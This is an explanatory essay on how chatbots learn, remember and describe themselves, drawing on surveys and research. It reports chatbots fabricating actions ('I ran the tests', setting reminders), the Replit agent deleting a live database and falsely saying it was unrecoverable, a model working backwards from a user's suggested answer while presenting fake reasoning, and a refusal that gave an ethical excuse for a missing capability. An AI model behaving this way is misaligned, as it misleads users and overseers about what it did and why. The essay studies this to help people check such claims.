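Some researchers are trying to build models that keep learning as they read. In *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024), a group at Google added a small memory network whose weights change with each new piece of text. The memory tries to predict a value v from a key k, both computed from the text. Its error, ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖², serves as a measure of surprise, and the update is

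Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ, where Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

M represents the memory's weights. The term θ∇ℓ changes them more when the text is surprising, η carries some of that surprise into the text that follows, and α makes old material fade. If α stayed at 0.01, about 37% of an earlier contribution would remain after 100 updates.

The same group's *Nested Learning* (2025) extends this to a model called Hope, in which some parts update often and others rarely, so that different parts keep information for different lengths of time. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, December 2025) uses a simpler method, in which the model continues next-token training on the text in its context. With 3 billion weights, the model predicted long texts about as well as a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding a specific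 detail in a long text, which a standard transformer can look up because it keeps the numbers it computed for every token.

These experiments mostly concern memory within one long text, and the models are small. Making lasting changes to the weights for each user would raise further problems. A server can now answer many people at once with one set of weights. Separate copies of even an 8-billion-weight model for 100 million users would need 1.6 million terabytes. Storing only a small set of changes for each user would take far less space, but new training can still damage what a model has already learned. Long runs of edits with ROME and MEMIT caused such damage.

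A developer would also have to check whether a model that passed its safety tests still behaved well after months of learning from one person, who might be trying to corrupt it. Deletion would be harder too, because a user can remove a note about a sister in Oslo from a list, but training would spread that fact across the weights instead of storing it as a separate entry.

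## What people believe about chatbots and what chatbots say about themselves

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the research firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults in the United States what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The most popular answer, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. The remaining 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". These figures come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of the survey's public data.

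Regular users gave almost the same answers, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample and must have been larger for regular users alone, so the survey shows no real difference. That makes sense, because a retrieved answer and a generated one look alike. Someone can learn from months of use that a chatbot is good at drafting letters without learning how it drafts them.

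The database answer is partly right. If a chatbot searches the web for today's exchange rate, software does look something up. But the search returns web pages rather than an exact answer, and the model can make mistakes when it writes a reply from them. Without a search, the model computes the reply from its weights, which contain no table of questions and answers. The script answer also has some basis in experience, since many older customer-service chatbots chose from prewritten replies.

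Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the answer counted as correct is incomplete, because it leaves out later training, search and other tools. A well-informed person could have hesitated between the first and last answers in the survey, so the 28% is the share who picked the best of four descriptions, not the share who understand the system.

In the same survey, 51% of respondents knew that hallucination means making things up. Another 21% took the word literally and thought the AI creates images in its mind. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% chose reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote down rules.

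*How do people think AI works?* suggests that the database belief leads people to trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but correcting the belief may not be enough. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which briefly explaining how a model works and what its limitations are didn't make people less likely to adopt its wrong recommendations. Someone who knows that a chatbot predicts words may still have no way to tell which of its statements are false.

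### What people think chatbots remember

Lin describes two opposite mistakes about memory. Some people think a chatbot learns from and remembers every conversation, while others think it starts from nothing each time. Both ideas are partly right, because the weights stay fixed during use but a memory function can put notes from earlier conversations back into the context.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation, and others thought their chats went into the model's training data. A third group thought the software summarised or selected information, and one of them was nearly right in describing extracts that the model stores in a separate "memory". Many said they didn't know how it worked, and a participant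 who worked on AI research had never used the function.

The researchers call the first idea a misconception, but it was true of ChatGPT before April 2024 and is still true when a user turns memory off. The second idea is wrong about how memory works, but the worry behind it is reasonable, since companies can train later models on chats if their terms and the user's settings allow it. A sample of eighteen young people is too small to show how common each belief is.

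ChatGPT appears to save most memories without an explicit request, though people may assume that a chatbot saves only what they ask it to save. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT histories that 80 users had downloaded and donated. They searched the messages that had triggered the memories for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%.

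The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, because the search could have missed requests in languages other than English. The search words that the paper lists are English, and 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Even if the search missed several times as many requests as it found, ChatGPT would still have saved most of the memories on its own. OpenAI's rules allowed the model to do this for useful details, but not for sensitive information unless the user asked. About 7% of the memories contained information in the special categories of European data protection law, most often about health. That percentage is rough, because a language model labelled the memories and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

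### Requests a chatbot can't carry out

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for mistaken beliefs in what people asked a chatbot to do, rather than in what they said in surveys or interviews. They used conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with a free service that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The service could only read and write text, with no web access, no way to run code and no memory of earlier chats, so a request that needed any of these missing features suggested a mistaken belief.

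A language model screened 11,429 conversations that included Python code, and the researchers read the 754 that remained after screening and cleaning. They found 450 with at least one such request. This table shows the four most common kinds, how often the chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something, and how many users (identified by internet address) made the same kind of request in more than one conversation:

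| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | Chatbot stated a limit | Users who repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Producing an image, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

Only eight conversations involved memory of an earlier chat. In one, a user said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the chatbot asked, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" although it had no record of that conversation.

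People kept giving the chatbot links but didn't come back to ask for another picture. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a missing picture is obvious, whereas a model can write a plausible summary of a page it has never received. If so, the chatbot's false replies helped the misconception persist. But the data can't rule out that people whose requests visibly failed stopped using the service. Some users may also have been testing the chatbot, so their requests may not reflect real beliefs.

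### Why "I checked" can be false

One user asked the chatbot to remind them to call someone in two days. It replied that it had set a reminder for 2pm, although it had no reminder function and the user hadn't mentioned a time.

In a product that can set reminders, the model first writes a request in a special format, with the task and the time. Other software recognises the format, creates the reminder and adds a confirmation to the context. The model then writes "I have set a reminder". In a product without this function, the model can still write the same sentence, because it is a likely reply to the user's request, but the user will not get a reminder.

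A chatbot can likewise say "I checked" without having checked anything. In another conversation, a user asked the chatbot to test its code if it could, and it claimed to have tested the code on another website. In a third, it listed "key points" from a linked page but described a different method from the one on the page. People usually write "I tested it" after they have tested something. A model trained on their text learns the contexts in which that sentence appears, and can produce it without running a test.

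"I'll remember that" is harder to judge, because it can be true for the rest of the chat and false the next day if the software saved no note and can't search the old chat.

A user playing a chess-style game with the chatbot asked it to choose moves with a random function. It replied that the function had returned the number 3. The user later asked whether it had really called a function or made the numbers up, and it answered that the numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". That answer happened to be right, but the model had no record of a function call when it produced either statement. A follow-up question therefore produces more text, which may be more or less accurate than the first answer.

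Post-training can make this worse if raters reward a reply that sounds helpful and can't see whether the action took place. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report that found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that can use tools, "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests". Current chatbots can do many of the things that the 2023 service couldn't, which removes one source of false claims. But it makes the remaining false claims harder to spot, because a statement like "I ran the tests" is now often true.

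A false statement can do more damage when it comes from an agent that can change files or databases. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted data from a live database and then stated that the data could not be restored. Jason Lemkin, the software investor testing it, reported that he tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded. A user who trusted the agent's statement might not have tried.

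### Why a model's explanation can differ from its calculation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

In the attribution graph, however, one group of features estimated that the sum was about 92, and another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. Together these were enough to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5, and the graph showed no sign of carrying a 1.

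The model learned to add and to explain addition from different examples. Predicting the number after "36 + 59 =" required some method that gives the right digits, and training strengthened whatever worked. Predicting an explanation required matching what people write when they explain a sum, which is usually the school method. Next-token training doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, points out that models learn their own strategies during training and that even their developers don't understand most of them.

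The explanation is still useful for checking the answer, because carrying the 1 does give 95. It is false only as an account of what the network did. People also often estimate a sum and fix the last digit, and might describe the school method if asked to explain it.

A mismatch matters more when the explanation hides the real reason for an answer. The model had claimed to use a calculator on a cosine problem. In another version of that problem, Lindsey and colleagues told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, but the true value is about 0.755. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, while its written reasoning presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

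When the researchers then changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently changed to reach the new one. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model kept getting the right result whatever the user suggested. These few examples come from one small model that has since been replaced, and the graphs can miss parts of a calculation. But changing the suggested answer is an independent check, and it supports the same conclusion about which reasoning was genuine.

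### Evidence that models can detect some internal states

A model's statements about itself are sometimes connected to what happens inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, October 2025) tested this by changing a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it detected the change.

Lindsey first needed a pattern of activity that stood for a concept, such as bread. He recorded the numbers at one layer when the prompt was "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words:

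v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

He then added this pattern to the model's activity during a different conversation:

h′ = h + s × v

Here h is the model's normal activity at that layer, and s sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The report had to come first because the injection could otherwise have made the model write "bread", and the model could then have inferred from its own text that something was wrong.

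Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. When nothing was injected, the standard commercial models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

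The model did much worse without the explanation. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", its answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept in 2 of 50 trials. Base models did no better than chance, and some versions of Claude with less training to refuse requests often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and notes that an injected pattern is unlike anything that occurs in a model's normal use.

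In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it answered that the word was an accident. If he had added the activity pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Its answer about intention depended on its earlier internal activity, but the reason it gave was false.

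Researchers outside Anthropic have since found similar effects in models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the main result in Qwen-32B. The researchers applied the injection only while the model processed the first turn, so they were no longer changing its activity when it answered. They also looked at the probabilities of possible answers, which can reveal a weak signal even when the model's most likely reply is that it noticed nothing.

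*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews further tests. Vogel (2025) found that a Qwen model's tendency to answer "yes" depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the effect and examined a simpler explanation. Injecting "bread" may make the network assign a higher probability to text about bread and a lower one to an ordinary prompt about something else. This mismatch could lead the model to report that something is odd without examining its own state in any richer sense.

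Training can make detection much more reliable. Rivera and Africa (2026) raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms, using a small amount of fine-tuning. The models also correctly named 71.2% of concepts they hadn't seen in that training. This suggests that the information is available inside the network and that ordinary training does little to connect it to what the model writes. The result doesn't show that a model trained to detect injections would also explain its arithmetic correctly, which would require access to a different process.

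Some of a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state, and others repeat what people usually say. A user can't tell which is which from the wording.

### What a user can check

The best evidence that a chatbot did something is a record that the model didn't write, such as a saved note, the output of a tool or the source itself.

| What the chatbot writes | What to check |
|---|---|
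| "I'll remember that" | Whether a note appears in the memory settings |
| "I read the page" | Whether the product shows that it opened the page, and whether the page contains the claim |
| "I ran the code" | Whether the chat shows a tool's output, and whether running the code again gives the same result |
| "The data can't be restored" | The backup or version history |
| "I chose this because..." | Whether the answer changes in a new chat without the supposed reason |

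The last of these is the hardest to check, because most products keep no readable record of why a model chose an answer. Leaving out a hint and asking again is a simple version of what Lindsey and colleagues did with the cosine problem. Answers vary by chance, so one changed answer isn't enough to show that the hint was the cause.

Chatbots can be wrong about what they can do. In the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues studied, the chatbot sometimes claimed abilities it didn't have. It once refused to help with web scraping, saying this was unethical, when the actual obstacle was that it had no internet access. The researchers recommend that products show their capabilities, and any common features they lack, outside the conversation.

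A tool record shows that the software opened a page or ran a program, but the model can still misreport the result. A missing record can also mislead. Dash and colleagues identified saved memories by the message "Model set context updated", which ChatGPT's memory tool leaves in the data that users can download. If ChatGPT says "I'll remember that" and no such message follows, it didn't save a note with that tool at that point. But ChatGPT can now write notes from past chats in the background, so the information may still turn up in a later conversation.
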